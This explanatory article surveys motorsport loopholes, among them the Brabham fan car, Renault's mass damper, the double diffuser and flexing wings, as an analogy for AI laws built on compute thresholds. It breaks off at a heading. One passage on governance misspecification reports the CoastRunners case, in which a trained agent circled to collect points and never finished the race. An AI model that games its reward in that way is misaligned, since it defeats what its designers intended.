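# Loopholes in motorsport's technical rules and what they teach about AI rules based on compute thresholds

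## What is a loophole in a technical rule?

A loophole in a technical rule is a gap that lets a design satisfy the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Motor racing has a long record of loopholes because its governing bodies control cars largely by measurement, and its teams pay engineers to make cars faster in ways the measurements don't detect. Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on measurement too, most often of the computation a developer used to train a model.

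For the 1981 season, FISA, then Formula 1's governing body, banned the sliding skirts that sealed the air under the cars and set a minimum ground clearance of 60 mm, according to Autosport's *The car that revived Brabham as an F1 force*. Both changes weakened the suction that held cars to the track in corners. Brabham's designer, Gordon Murray, responded with a suspension that sank under air pressure during the first lap and rose again on the slow lap back to the pits. By Murray's account in Motor Sport's *Gordon Murray*, the car had 60 mm of clearance when officials could measure it but raced with only a very small gap beneath it.

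In AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses a training threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to identify the most powerful models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish said a regulator who looked only at the threshold could miss strong models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

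Ground clearance and training computation are both proxies, measurable quantities that a rule uses in place of what regulators care about, which is cornering speed in racing and dangerous capability in AI. A threshold is the value of a proxy at which legal duties begin. A developer may freely cross a threshold but must then, for example, report to the government. Racing's numbers are mostly limits, and a car that breaks a limit is illegal, so racing engineers have a stronger reason to design around the number.

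A numerical limit also needs a test procedure, the prescribed way of measuring whether a car or a model complies. For 2026 the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which writes and enforces Formula 1's rules, capped the engines' compression ratio, a measure of how much the piston squeezes the fuel and air, at 16:1. Officials were to measure the ratio at ambient temperature, but metal expands when it heats up, so the ratio can change as the engine warms. The FIA acknowledged in a statement to PlanetF1, reported in *F1 2026 engine 'loophole' claims*, that the rules did not require a hot measurement. Its *Amendments to 2026 F1 Regulations* later added one, effective from 1 June 2026. The cap stayed at 16:1, but an engine that passed the old test could fail the new one.

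### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI laws set thresholds on the total number of operations, not the number per second, although writers use nearly the same abbreviation for both. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶.

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which the model learns from text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A count that covers only pretraining will be lower than one that covers both. Anthropic's figures cover both stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a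 LessWrong post that cites a clarification by McCandlish. Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model uses when it answers or acts. It grows with every use, and a threshold on training compute does not count it.

### Four situations that share a name

People call many things loopholes, and the differences affect what a regulator can usefully do.

In the plainest kind of loophole, someone accepts a rule and builds something that complies with its wording but defeats its purpose. Both racing teams and states do this. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that the missile did not violate the agreement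 because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once.

In a disputed reading, the parties disagree about what the words require. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a sign forbidding vehicles in a park, which certainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. Formula 1 had such a dispute over flexible wings. Some wings passed every prescribed load test, yet the FIA considered that they could breach a separate article requiring bodywork to be "rigidly secured and immobile". Tim Goss, the FIA's technical director for single-seaters, conceded in the FIA's *Flexible strategies* (2023) that nothing can be totally rigid, so both sides had some basis for their reading. The Republic reported a similar dispute over the 2026 engines, in which some rivals suggested that Mercedes had found a way to beat the cold test, while Mercedes maintained that its engine was fully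 legal.

Concealed cheating differs from using a loophole because the car does not comply and the team hides the facts. Under the FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026), liability is strict, so the FIA need not prove intent and an honest mistake is still a breach. Wilful concealment, however, counts towards a heavier penalty, and the five-year time limit for bringing a case starts only when the FIA learns of the hidden facts. Secrecy alone is not fraud, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Murray also installed a dummy box of wires and pipes in the Brabham, which drew the inspectors' attention away from the small valve that the system relied on. If Murray's account is right, the car still met the clearance rule as officials applied it.

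A threshold can also go out of date without anyone trying to avoid it, which seems to be what happened with the Claude models. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms as well as more computation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the old one, and it expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation, IT之家 reported. A company that had kept its compute totals down to escape the law would be unlikely to ask for this. The result for the public may be the same as with a deliberate loophole, because a powerful model is still outside the rule. But a clause against evasion would not fix the problem, so someone has to change the threshold or choose a different measure.

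### Rules and standards

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by not writing numbers at all. Legal scholars distinguish a rule, a fixed line set in advance, from a standard, a judgement that someone makes afterwards. In an example from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. Schauer also supplied the usual terms for how a rule can fail to fit its purpose. The speed limit is overinclusive because it forbids some safe driving above 55, and underinclusive because it permits some dangerous driving below it.

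In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create because lawmakers must settle its content before people act. A standard costs more to use because people must work out what it requires before they act, and a court or official must do so again when judging them. Where people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. Kaplow also distinguished the choice of when to settle a law's content from the choice of how detailed to make it. A rule that runs to many pages is still a rule, so a regulator who closes a gap by adding a clause has not moved closer to a standard.

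A rule is worth the effort of drafting when the same question comes up again and again. This happens often in Formula 1, which has 11 teams with two cars each and up to 24 events a year. It happens less in frontier AI, because few companies train the largest models and each new model differs from the last. But a compute threshold still helps AI developers, because they can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, whereas they may not learn what the model can do until it exists.

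A published limit gives engineers certainty, but it also lets them design right up to it. To guard against this, Formula 1 uses both rules and standards. Its load tests for wings are rules, while its requirement that bodywork be rigid, which no material can literally meet, works more like a standard. The FIA relied on the rigidity requirement in 2023, when the load tests no longer caught how some wings flexed.

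### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for the failure of a proxy in law. The term comes from AI safety research, where "misspecification" means that a system's behaviour departs from what its designers wanted. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They rewarded the agent for points, assuming that points would come from finishing quickly. Although it hit other boats and sometimes caught fire, the agent scored higher by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses and never finishing the race.

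Technical researchers distinguish between what a designer ideally wants, what the designer writes down and what the finished system does. The article applies the same distinction to law, where the three become the purpose of a rule, the legal regime with its proxies, and the effects of that regime once officials interpret and enforce it. Governance misspecification occurs when those effects fail to serve the purpose. According to the article, a well-made rule may still cover somewhat too much or too little, because a simple line is easier to follow and enforce.

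Their historical case closest to AI thresholds concerns American export controls on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 set the threshold at 195. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 figure.

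Changing the threshold did not keep the controls effective. By the late 1990s, anyone with enough commercially available computers could link them into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines no longer restricted much. The MTOPS controls still stayed in force until 2006. The authors estimate that for nearly seven years, the metric had no significant relation to the regime's purpose.

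The parallel is not exact, because the supercomputer limits measured a rate and AI thresholds measure a total. The paper still predicts that the effect of a training-compute threshold will change in two ways. As computation gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold, and as training gets more efficient, more capable models will fall below it. Anthropic's figures support the second prediction. Misspecification in this sense does not depend on motive, since either a buyer dodging the export controls or a laboratory that needed the computing power could build a cluster.

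The article's remedies include frequent review, quick updating and a statement of purpose in the text of the rule. Formula 1's rulebook contains such a statement, though the statement has to work within a fairly elaborate system of committees and courts.

### How Formula 1 makes and applies its rules

The FIA is a private body. It has power over the teams because anyone who takes part in the championship agrees to its regulations and to the jurisdiction of its stewards and courts. The law site Secjure compares it to a legislature combined with a regulator, because it drafts, updates and enforces the rules.

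Changes to the technical regulations, which govern the design of the cars, normally go through advisory committees and then the F1 Commission, where the FIA, the teams and Formula One Management (FOM), the commercial side of the sport, vote. From 2026, an ordinary majority requires the FIA, FOM and four of the 11 teams instead of six, according to Motorsport.com's *FIA and F1 agree new five-year Concorde Governance Agreement*. A change can therefore pass with seven teams opposed. A super majority now requires six teams instead of eight. The FIA's World Motor Sport Council must then approve the change, as the FIA's *Formula 1 Commission meeting* (2026) noted of those agreed that June. Safety amendments need only the Council's approval. The rules are revised often, and the FIA's *Technical Regulations* (2026) had reached their seventeenth issue by 28 April.

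Between formal amendments, the FIA issues technical directives, which tell teams how it will interpret or check an existing rule. They are advisory and may not add obligations beyond the regulations. PlanetF1's *What is a Technical Directive in F1?* explains that a directive can announce a new legality test or fill in until a formal rule change. The practice took shape in the early 1990s under Max Mosley, then the FIA's president. A team could show the FIA an idea in confidence and get an opinion on it before racing the part. Autosport's *Why F1's secret rulebook is causing angst among the ranks* describes how some teams would instead propose a device they suspected a rival of using, hoping the FIA would reject it and force the rival to remove it.

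At each event, scrutineers inspect and measure the cars. The stewards, a panel appointed for the event, decide whether a car has broken the rules. A competitor who doubts the legality of another car can lodge a protest with a deposit of €20,000. Most final decisions can be appealed to the International Court of Appeal, and a penalty under appeal is normally suspended until the court rules. The stewards and the courts, not the FIA's own engineers, have final authority over what the regulations mean. A technical directive is in effect advance notice of the case the FIA would put to the stewards.

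The FIA lists eight objectives for the championship, including sporting fairness and preserving Formula 1's "unique technology, innovation, and engineering challenge". Anyone who interprets the regulations must do so in a way that furthers these objectives. A team that has found a gap in the wording can therefore cite the innovation objective, while its rivals cite fairness.

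## Which gaps in wording have racing teams used?

Racing teams have used four main kinds of gap in the wording of technical rules. In the first, a rule depends on a device's purpose but does not define purpose. In the second, a rule treats two categories of part differently but does not clearly separate them. In the third, a rule grants one group a concession on terms that another group can also meet. In the fourth, a rule requires a minimum number of cars, which a manufacturer can build without making the kind of car the rule makers wanted. In all five cases below that concern a device rather than a production count, the first officials to rule on the device let it race.

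F1 Chronicle's *Why Loopholes Keep Beating The F1 Rulebook* uses a broader classification of loopholes, which includes parts that pass a prescribed test but behave differently on the track. In the cases in this section, inspectors could examine the device itself, and the dispute was about the wording of the rules.

### "Primary function": the Brabham fan car, 1978

Formula 1's 1978 rules required every aerodynamic device to be "firmly fixed whilst the car is in motion". They defined such a device as any part "whose primary function is to influence aerodynamic performance", according to Motor Sport's *1978 Swedish Grand Prix*. The aim was to stop teams using moving parts to change downforce, the air pressure that pushes a car onto the track. Sportscars.tv's *80's F1 Cars* claims that the rule makers meant to cover fans as well as movable wings, because the Chaparral, an American sports car,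 had already used fans to suck itself to the ground. RACER's *Won and done* (2021) recounts that Colin Chapman, the head of the Lotus team, made a similar point at the time. If they were right, the rule was meant to prevent something much like the Brabham.

Gordon Murray, who later devised Brabham's sinking suspension, needed an answer to the Lotus 79, whose underside formed tunnels that lowered the air pressure beneath the car. Brabham's Alfa Romeo engine was too wide to leave room for such tunnels. Murray reread the rules, which did not define "primary function", and asked a lawyer friend what the phrase meant. In a book extract published by Motor Sport, Murray recalls that the friend asked how many functions the device had. When Murray said two, the friend replied that the primary one was whichever had more than half the influence.

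Motor Sport's 1978 report *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan* describes the layout. Murray laid a large radiator flat on top of the engine, sealed the engine and gearbox off from the outside air, and mounted a fan behind the gearbox. Flexible skirts, which the rules expressly allowed, closed most of the gap between the floor and the ground. The fan pulled air out of the sealed compartment. Some of that air came down through the radiator and cooled the engine. The rest came from under the car, so the pressure there fell and the atmosphere pressed the car down.

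The engine drove the fan through the gearbox, so the suction depended on engine speed rather than road speed. Brabham's second driver, John Watson, told RACER that this gave the car downforce in slow corners that the Lotus lacked. The suction also helped from a standstill. Motor Sport's *Vacuum clean-up* describes how Niki Lauda, the team's lead driver, dropped the clutch at 12,000 rpm and the rear wheels didn't even chirp.

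Nobody has a reliable figure for how much lap time the fan saved, partly because Brabham hid the gain. Its drivers qualified for the Swedish Grand Prix on full fuel tanks and still took second and third on the grid. Lauda won the race and, by his own account, took care not to let his lead look too big. The car also had a powerful Alfa Romeo engine, and Murray's new layout had improved the airflow by removing the radiators from the nose. Motor Sport concluded that nobody could know how much of the win came from the fan.

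Before the race, Brabham had described the system to the Commission Sportive Internationale (CSI), then the sport's governing body, which accepted Murray's word without seeing the car. Lotus, Tyrrell, McLaren and Surtees protested jointly in Sweden that the fan was a movable aerodynamic device. Frank Williams also complained about the sliding plates that sealed the engine compartment. The Swedish stewards rejected all the protests, but the CSI banned fans six days after the race.

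In 1978 Murray estimated that 70% of the fan's work was cooling the engine and 30% was producing downforce, and CSI inspectors later more or less agreed. Murray has since put the split at 60 to 40, and has also recalled that the inspectors measured a little over 55% of the air going through the radiator. All of these figures pass the lawyer's test. But share of airflow is a strange measure of function, because the better the skirts sealed, the less air came from under the car and the stronger the suction became. An improvement in downforce could therefore have raised the share that counted as cooling.

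The CSI could instead have asked why Brabham fitted the fan. The answer would have been less clear than the team's rivals claimed, because Murray's original radiators had failed and the car needed a new cooling system. Murray also insists that the team never denied the suction and argued only that it was secondary to cooling. Still, it is hard to believe that Brabham would have gone to such trouble just to cool the engine.

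### Suspension or not: Renault's mass damper, 2006

By 2006 the equivalent rule, Article 3.15, no longer depended on a part's primary function. It covered "any specific part of the car influencing its aerodynamic performance", and required such a part to stay rigid and immobile relative to the sprung part of the car, meaning the body and everything else that rides on the suspension. The new wording closed the gap that Murray had used. Read literally, however, it also banned springs and dampers, which have to move and which influence a car's aerodynamics by controlling how high and how level it runs. Nobody thought the rule outlawed suspension, so a moving part could be legal or illegal depending on whether it counted as suspension.

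Renault's device was a 5 to 10 kg weight held between two springs in a casing inside the car's nose. When a bump made the nose bounce, the weight moved out of step with it and absorbed part of the motion, so the load on the front tyres varied less and they gripped better. Engineers use the same principle to steady tall buildings in the wind.

Renault first raced the damper in September 2005, and about seven teams were using something similar by the following summer. The team's data showed a significant improvement in how the front of the car rode bumps, but neither ruling on the device gives a lap time. RaceFans reports that none of the teams that copied it gained as much as Renault did.

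The FIA's engineers regarded mass dampers as legal until July 2006, when they told the teams that recent evidence showed the dampers' main purpose was aerodynamic. The stewards at the German Grand Prix considered the matter on 28 July, and Autosport's *The full decision by the stewards* reproduces their reasoning. All sides agreed that no regulation specifically banned mass dampers. The FIA's representatives also accepted that the dampers could affect the airflow only indirectly, by letting a team run stiffer suspension and a lower car.

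Renault's best argument was that ordinary hydraulic dampers also have moving parts inside a casing and that, according to its data, stiffening them changed the car's aerodynamic behaviour ten times as much as the mass damper did. The stewards disregarded the FIA's new evidence because it was confidential and Renault had no chance to challenge it. They ruled the mass damper permissible but added that the FIA seemed to have good reason to worry about how such devices were developing.

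The FIA appealed against its own stewards' decision. In the FIA International Court of Appeal's *Appeal against Decision N°8 handed down by the Stewards of the Meeting* (2006), Renault's expert described the aerodynamic benefit as small, secondary and incidental to controlling vibration. This was essentially the fan car's defence, and it might have worked under the 1978 wording. The judges held that Article 3.15 applied however small the benefit was, and the damper's weight plainly moved. They also held that the damper was not suspension, because the regulations defined suspension as the means of suspending the wheels from the chassis by a spring medium. They ruled the device illegal on 22 August.

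The ruling fits the words of Article 3.15, but it stretched a rule about aerodynamic parts to cover a weight the airflow never touched. The judges did not answer Renault's comparison directly. If hydraulic dampers influence the airflow more and move just as freely, they must be legal, and the mass damper illegal, because of their category rather than the size of their effect.

### Steering or suspension: Mercedes' dual-axis steering, 2020

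In 2020, a Mercedes device was allowed because it fell outside the definition of suspension, the same reason Renault's damper had been banned. Formula 1's rules that year forbade adjusting the suspension while the car was moving, which kept out systems that would retune the car from corner to corner. Steering had to be exempt, since a driver cannot steer without changing the angle of the front wheels. But the rules did not limit steering to rotating the steering wheel, or to turning both front wheels the same way.

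Mercedes' dual-axis steering let the driver push and pull the steering wheel as well as turn it. Racing cars usually run with their front wheels pointing slightly outwards, which helps them turn into a corner but scrubs the tyres on the straights. When the driver pulled the steering wheel back on a straight, the front wheels moved closer to parallel. Pushing it forward restored the original angle for the next corner.

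F1 Chronicle describes the benefit as control over the condition of the front tyres, especially while the driver warmed them up for a qualifying lap. The gain in seconds is hard to estimate because it would vary with the circuit, the weather and how well the car already warmed its tyres.

Red Bull protested at the Austrian Grand Prix, the first race of the delayed 2020 season, arguing among other things that the system adjusted the suspension while the car was moving. The objection had some merit, because teams normally set this angle in the garage as part of the suspension set-up, and Mercedes had found a way to change it at speed. The stewards rejected the protest, finding that the device was part of an unconventional steering system and so shared the exemptions that steering needs. It stayed legal for that season, but the 2021 rules banned it.

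In both disputes, officials classified the device by how it worked. The mass damper had no connection to the wheels, so it was not suspension. The Mercedes system worked through the steering wheel, so it was steering, even though it did not turn the car left or right. Suspension parts were allowed to move, but nobody could adjust them while the car was moving, so a team might want a device to count as suspension in one year and not in another.

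### A hole or a gap: the double diffuser, 2009

A diffuser is the upswept rear section of a car's floor, which lowers the pressure under the car by managing how air leaves the underside. For 2009 the FIA restricted diffusers as part of a wider effort to make overtaking easier, since a following car keeps more grip when the car ahead disturbs the air less. In a preamble to Article 3, which covers bodywork, the FIA said that one aim was to minimise the harm a car's wake does to a following car.

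The limits depended on which surfaces were visible from underneath the car. Just behind the rear axle, no bodywork visible from below could sit more than 175 mm above the reference plane, the lowest level of the floor. Further forward, the visible floor had to lie on two flat levels, the reference plane and a higher step plane, joined by a vertical wall. Under one sentence in the rules, the wall was unnecessary wherever no surface on the step plane was visible directly above the edge of the reference plane.

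Brawn, Toyota and Williams used that exception in their diffusers. According to the judgment in F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal*, the three teams shaped the two levels so that they did not overlap at certain points, and left out the wall there. Air flowed through these gaps into a second diffuser above the first. The 175 mm limit did not apply to the upper diffuser, because the lower one hid it from anyone looking straight up. Before the hearing, a RaceFans writer similarly argued that the upper tier fell outside rules headed "bodywork facing the ground".

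Ferrari, Red Bull and Renault objected that the walls had to be continuous and airtight, and that the openings were holes. The rules allowed fully enclosed holes in the floor only where no part of the car was visible through them. *Diffusers legal* reported that Ferrari's lawyer, Nigel Tozzi, told the court, "Anyone with a command of English will tell you it is a hole". The other side argued that a hole is an opening in a surface, whereas these openings lay between two continuous surfaces.

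The season's results suggest that the gain was large but don't show how large. Brawn's Jenson Button won six of the first seven races, but Toyota and Williams used the same idea and neither won a race all year.

The stewards at the Australian Grand Prix declared all three cars legal on 26 March, and the International Court of Appeal upheld their decision on 15 April. The court accepted that the openings were gaps between surfaces. It was willing in principle to use the preamble to interpret an ambiguous rule, but not to depart from clear text, and it found the preamble too general to enforce on its own.

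The FIA itself had argued for this limited role. It produced minutes from March 2008 in which Charlie Whiting, the head of its technical department, described the preamble as a safeguard. If downforce rose back to its 2006 level, the FIA could cite the preamble to justify changing the rules, but would not use it to punish a team. The preamble also had a second sentence against subverting the intention of a rule, but it applied only to teams that assumed infinite precision in certain dimensions. A broader version might have helped the protesters, but they would still have needed to prove that the double diffuser made a car's wake worse, and the judges found no conclusive evidence that it did.

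Renault cited the 2006 mass damper case, which it had lost, against its rivals. The court in that case had recommended that teams with a new device ask the FIA for clarification, and Renault argued that asking was compulsory. The judges pointed out that under the regulations clarification "may be sought", so the teams had no duty to ask.

The judges relied on the text of the rules in both cases, although the 2006 judgment can look like a ruling on a rule's purpose and the 2009 one a ruling on its letter. In 2006, Article 3.15 was broad enough to catch a device that its drafters had probably never imagined, while in 2009 the floor rules were so detailed that their own wording created a loophole. The court is not bound by its earlier decisions, according to a note in the FIA's index of its judgments, so a team could not safely predict the next case from these two. In a sports-car case decided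 in 2020, the judges observed that the FIA's regulations did not explain how to interpret them, and borrowed a test from French contract law, which asks what a reasonable person in the same situation would understand.

### A concession for someone else: Penske at Indianapolis, 1994

The United States Auto Club (USAC) ran the Indianapolis 500 under its own rules, while a different organisation governed the rest of the IndyCar season. Most of the leading teams used 2.65-litre V8s built for racing, with overhead camshafts close to the valves. USAC also admitted pushrod engines, an older design common in American road cars, in which a lower camshaft works the valves through long rods. To give builders who adapted such engines a chance against the racing V8s, USAC allowed pushrod engines 3.43 litres and a turbocharger pressure of 55 inches of mercury instead of 45.

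At first, a pushrod engine had to use some production parts to qualify for the extra capacity and pressure. USAC dropped that requirement in 1991, leaving the valve layout as the only condition. Ilmor, the British company that built Penske's racing engines, realized it could now design a pushrod engine purely for racing. It did so in secret for this one event, and Mercedes-Benz put its name on the engine.

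The concession gave a specialist a large advantage. The engine had 29% more capacity and 22% more pressure than rival engines, so at the same speed it could take in nearly 58% more air and burn correspondingly more fuel. Heavy valve gear kept it from turning as fast, which reduced the advantage, but it still produced 1,024 horsepower, by common estimates 150 to 200 more than its rivals. Al Unser Jr. started from pole position and won for Penske, and his teammate Emerson Fittipaldi led 145 of the 200 laps.

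USAC let the engine race. It had pushrods and met the stated limits, so there was little in the wording to dispute. USAC cut the permitted pressure afterwards. The rule was flawed because it used valve layout to identify the builders it was meant to help, those who worked from road-car engines. This worked well enough while only those builders had a reason to use pushrods, but a large enough concession gave everyone else a reason too.

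### Counting cars: homologation specials

Homologation is official approval that a car or part meets the rules. In some classes, a manufacturer must build a minimum number of cars to get it. The minimum is meant to separate cars a company makes to sell from cars it makes only to win races. A homologation special is a car that a manufacturer builds mainly to reach the minimum.

In the late 1960s the CSI limited sports-car prototypes to 3-litre engines. It allowed up to 5 litres for cars built in a series, partly so that existing cars such as the Ford GT40 and Lola T70 could keep racing, and for 1969 it cut the minimum series from 50 cars to 25. Porsche decided to build 25 examples of the 917, which was in effect a prototype with a 4.5-litre engine. When inspectors visited in March 1969, they found three complete cars and the rest in various stages of assembly, and refused approval. Porsche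 then finished the batch and lined up 25 cars outside the factory in April. The CSI approved the 917, which won the Le Mans 24 Hours in 1970 and 1971.

The GT1 class of the 1990s was for grand touring cars, and its rules required a road-going version. Porsche designed the 911 GT1 of 1996 as a racing car first, then built roughly twenty road cars so that it would qualify. The front of the structure came from the ordinary 911, but the engine sat ahead of the rear axle instead of behind it, as in a racing prototype. The organisers at Le Mans admitted the car, and two of them finished second and third overall on their first attempt.

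The counts were accurate in both cases, and the inspectors of 1969 were right not to count unfinished cars. But the count was evidence only that the cars existed, and the CSI had hoped it would also be evidence that somebody wanted to buy them. A manufacturer with enough money could build the minimum number just to be allowed to race.

Officials have applied homologation rules just as literally when it hurt a team. In 2008 the stewards of a GT race at Adria, in Italy, excluded two Prospeed Competition cars because the team had not obtained approval for their suspension arms. The International Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion. According to the FIA's summary, approval of the same parts after the race would have made no difference.

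## How have cars passed a test and behaved differently on the track?

Cars have passed a test and behaved differently on the track because officials test a car in a few chosen conditions and a race exposes it to many others. Officials might test the car while it is stationary, while its engine is cold or with a known weight pressing on a wing. During a race, air pushes on the bodywork, metal heats up and fluids run out. In the cases below, unlike those of the fan car and the double diffuser, the result depended on when and how officials measured the car.

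Officials test cars while they are stationary because the check is cheap, repeatable, and the same for every team. Some quantities are also very hard to measure in motion. Autosport describes measuring the flex of a wing on a moving car as impossible, so officials apply a static load in place of the force of the air. In *Gary Anderson on flexi F1 wings and the tricks behind them*, the former Formula 1 technical director says the rules on flexing stay somewhat vague because nobody can test every part under every possible load, and he traces the first test with a set load to 1999.

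An engineer who knows the test conditions only has to meet the limit during the test, and can choose whatever is fastest the rest of the time. If the fastest setting breaks the limit, the best car is one that changes between the garage and the track. Speed, heat or an emptying tank can cause that change, so the car doesn't need software that recognises a test.

### Brabham's sinking suspension, 1981

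Brabham's 1981 suspension gave the car 60 mm of ground clearance at rest and far less in the race. It relied on fluid passing slowly through a very small hole. Gordon Murray put a small hydraulic cylinder in the middle of each pull-rod, the link that works the spring. As the car gathered speed, downforce loaded the springs, which pushed fluid out of the cylinders through the hole. Murray sized the hole so that this took about a lap. A bump or corner was over too soon to move much fluid, but a whole lap of downforce lowered the car and kept it down. On the slowing-down lap, at about 40 mph, there was so little downforce that the springs pushed the fluid back.

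The system was unreliable at first. At Long Beach the car got stuck in either its lowered or its raised position, and Nelson Piquet raced there on ordinary springs. After a redesign, Piquet won in Argentina from pole position. Murray claims the car made twice the downforce of its rivals, but nobody else seems to have confirmed that figure.

Rivals suspected that the driver had a hidden control, so Murray invited them to search the cockpit, where there was none. Officials in Argentina then noticed that the Brabham's skirts were scuffed from touching the ground, which meant the car must have run below 60 mm. According to Motor Sport's extract from Murray's book, he agreed at once and reminded them that he had told them so before the season. He asked them to look at the other finishers, whose skirts were also scuffed because every car had run over kerbs. If officials had applied the clearance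 rule to moving cars, they might have had to disqualify the whole field.

Murray and Bernie Ecclestone, the team's owner, also proposed to their rivals a test on the track. Every team would put marker paint on its skirts, and any car that left paint on the circuit would lose its result. Nobody accepted. The offer was probably a bluff, but the refusal suggests that the other teams did not expect their own cars to keep 60 mm of ground clearance at speed either. A limit that no car can meet on the track effectively applies only to parked cars, and the governing body more or less conceded this at Monaco, when it allowed every team to fit a lever that lowered the car.

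### Water-cooled brakes, 1982

The following year, several British teams used a gap in how officials weighed cars. Cars had to weigh at least 580 kg, but teams could replace any used fluids except fuel before the weighing. Motor Sport's *Showboating and water-cooled brakes* explains that this allowance was a courtesy to save teams from disqualification over a couple of kilograms, and that teams typically added about 10 kg of oil and water.

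Lotus, Brabham, Williams and McLaren used Cosworth engines, which were much less powerful than the turbocharged engines of Renault and Ferrari, but their cars were simpler and could be far lighter than the minimum weight. They fitted large water tanks, supposedly to cool the brakes, and filled them after the race. Murray recalls about 30 kg of water in the Brabham, and Motor Sport reports 40 kg in the most extreme cases. Fearnley writes in *Watertight defence* that the cars started with full tanks and dumped the water during the race, while according to Motor Sport the tanks were empty until the finish. Either way, a car could race at around 550 kg and weigh 580 kg on the scales.

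Piquet won the Brazilian Grand Prix for Brabham, with Keke Rosberg second for Williams. Renault protested against those two cars but, as The Motorsport Archive's *Reflections* (2013) points out, against none of the other water-cooled finishers. Officials disqualified both, and Renault's Alain Prost inherited the win. Murray still calls the decision pure politics. Fearnley partly agrees, writing that the governing body would normally have let the result stand and closed the loophole afterwards. The governing body and the British teams were indeed fighting over control of the sport, but the teams' defence was weak. They argued that the regulations did not specifically forbid the tanks, but permission to replace used fluids hardly covers water that, if Motor Sport is right, was never in the car.

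Formula 1's current minimum mass applies on the track as well as at the weighing. The FIA's *2026 F1 Regulations* (2026) require a car to meet it "at all times during the Competition". Teams may add only compressed gas during the race, and a replacement part may not be heavier than the original. Under these limits a car generally gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the single weighing at the finish takes place when it is close to its lightest.

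### Flexible wings

Finding the worst case is harder with wings. The force of the air on a wing grows with roughly the square of the car's speed, so it is about four times as large at 300 km/h as at 150 km/h. Teams want that force in corners, but on straights it brings drag. A rear wing that leans back at high speed reduces some of the drag on straights while still providing downforce in corners. A flexing front wing instead changes the car's balance between slow and fast corners.

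Autosport reports that several serious accidents around 1999 involved rear wings that tilted under load, and the FIA responded with a load test at scrutineering. In such a test, officials press or pull on the wing with a set force at set points and measure how far it moves. The test has to allow some movement, and Autosport notes that engineers can design a part to deflect by roughly the amount allowed.

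The FIA has repeatedly toughened its tests. In early 2006 it asked Ferrari, McLaren and BMW-Sauber to change their rear wings. At Abu Dhabi in 2014, both Red Bulls failed a front-wing test and lost their qualifying results. RacingNews365 reports that the FIA accused the team of designing the wing to flex. The FIA introduced stiffer rear-wing tests in June 2021, with a 20% tolerance for the first month. Hughes wrote in *The mysterious case of F1's flexing rear wings* (2021) that at least seven of the ten teams were thought to be bending their rear wings backwards while passing the old test. By that November, Red Bull was alleging that Mercedes had found a way round the new test.

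In the 2025 season, wings that passed the FIA's tests could still move on the track. The FIA began the year with a new test of the slot gap, which is the space between the two main elements of the rear wing, because a gap that opened at speed would cut drag. It also mounted cameras on the cars in practice at the first race. Nikolas Tombazis, its single-seater director, said in an article by the FIA (2025) that the test soon proved insufficient. The FIA cut the permitted change in the gap from 2 mm to 0.75 mm at the next race and to 0.5 mm at the one after. It had already decided to tighten the front-wing tests, but delayed that change until the ninth race so that teams would not have to scrap existing wings.

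| Test | Start of 2025 | Later in 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front wing, about 1,000 N on both sides | 15 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm |
| Front wing, about 1,000 N on one side | 20 mm | 15 mm | 20 mm |
| Front-wing flap, about 60 N | 5 mm | 3 mm | 10 mm |
| Rear-wing slot gap, 75 kg at either end | 2 mm | 0.75 mm, then 0.5 mm | replaced by other tests |

The front-wing limits are looser for 2026, but this is not quite a retreat, because the cars and the loading points are different. The 2026 wings also have flaps that are allowed to flatten on the straights, so a team gains less by making them bend. Tombazis had predicted that the FIA might ease some tests for this reason. Autosport found the spread between the teams broadly similar after the 2025 change, though it thought Lewis Hamilton was exaggerating when he called the new test a waste of money.

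The 2026 rules are also meant to make the tests better predict how a car behaves on the track. Bodywork under test must behave in a "nominally linear elastic" way up to the highest load it meets while running, meaning that twice the force should produce about twice the movement. Without this requirement, a team could build a wing that stayed stiff up to the test load and gave way just beyond it. For the front of the floor, the rules also set a minimum force for each amount of movement, both as the load increases and as it comes off. A separate clause prohibits any system that circumvents the tests or is even "suspected of" doing so. This very broad power presumably exists because the FIA does not expect its list of test loads and points ever to be complete.

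Officials often test the wings between qualifying and the race, when teams may not change their cars, so a team can't fit a stiff wing for the inspection and race a softer one. This timing doesn't prevent a team from using one wing that is stiff enough to pass in the garage but bends at 300 km/h.

### The compression-ratio dispute, 2026

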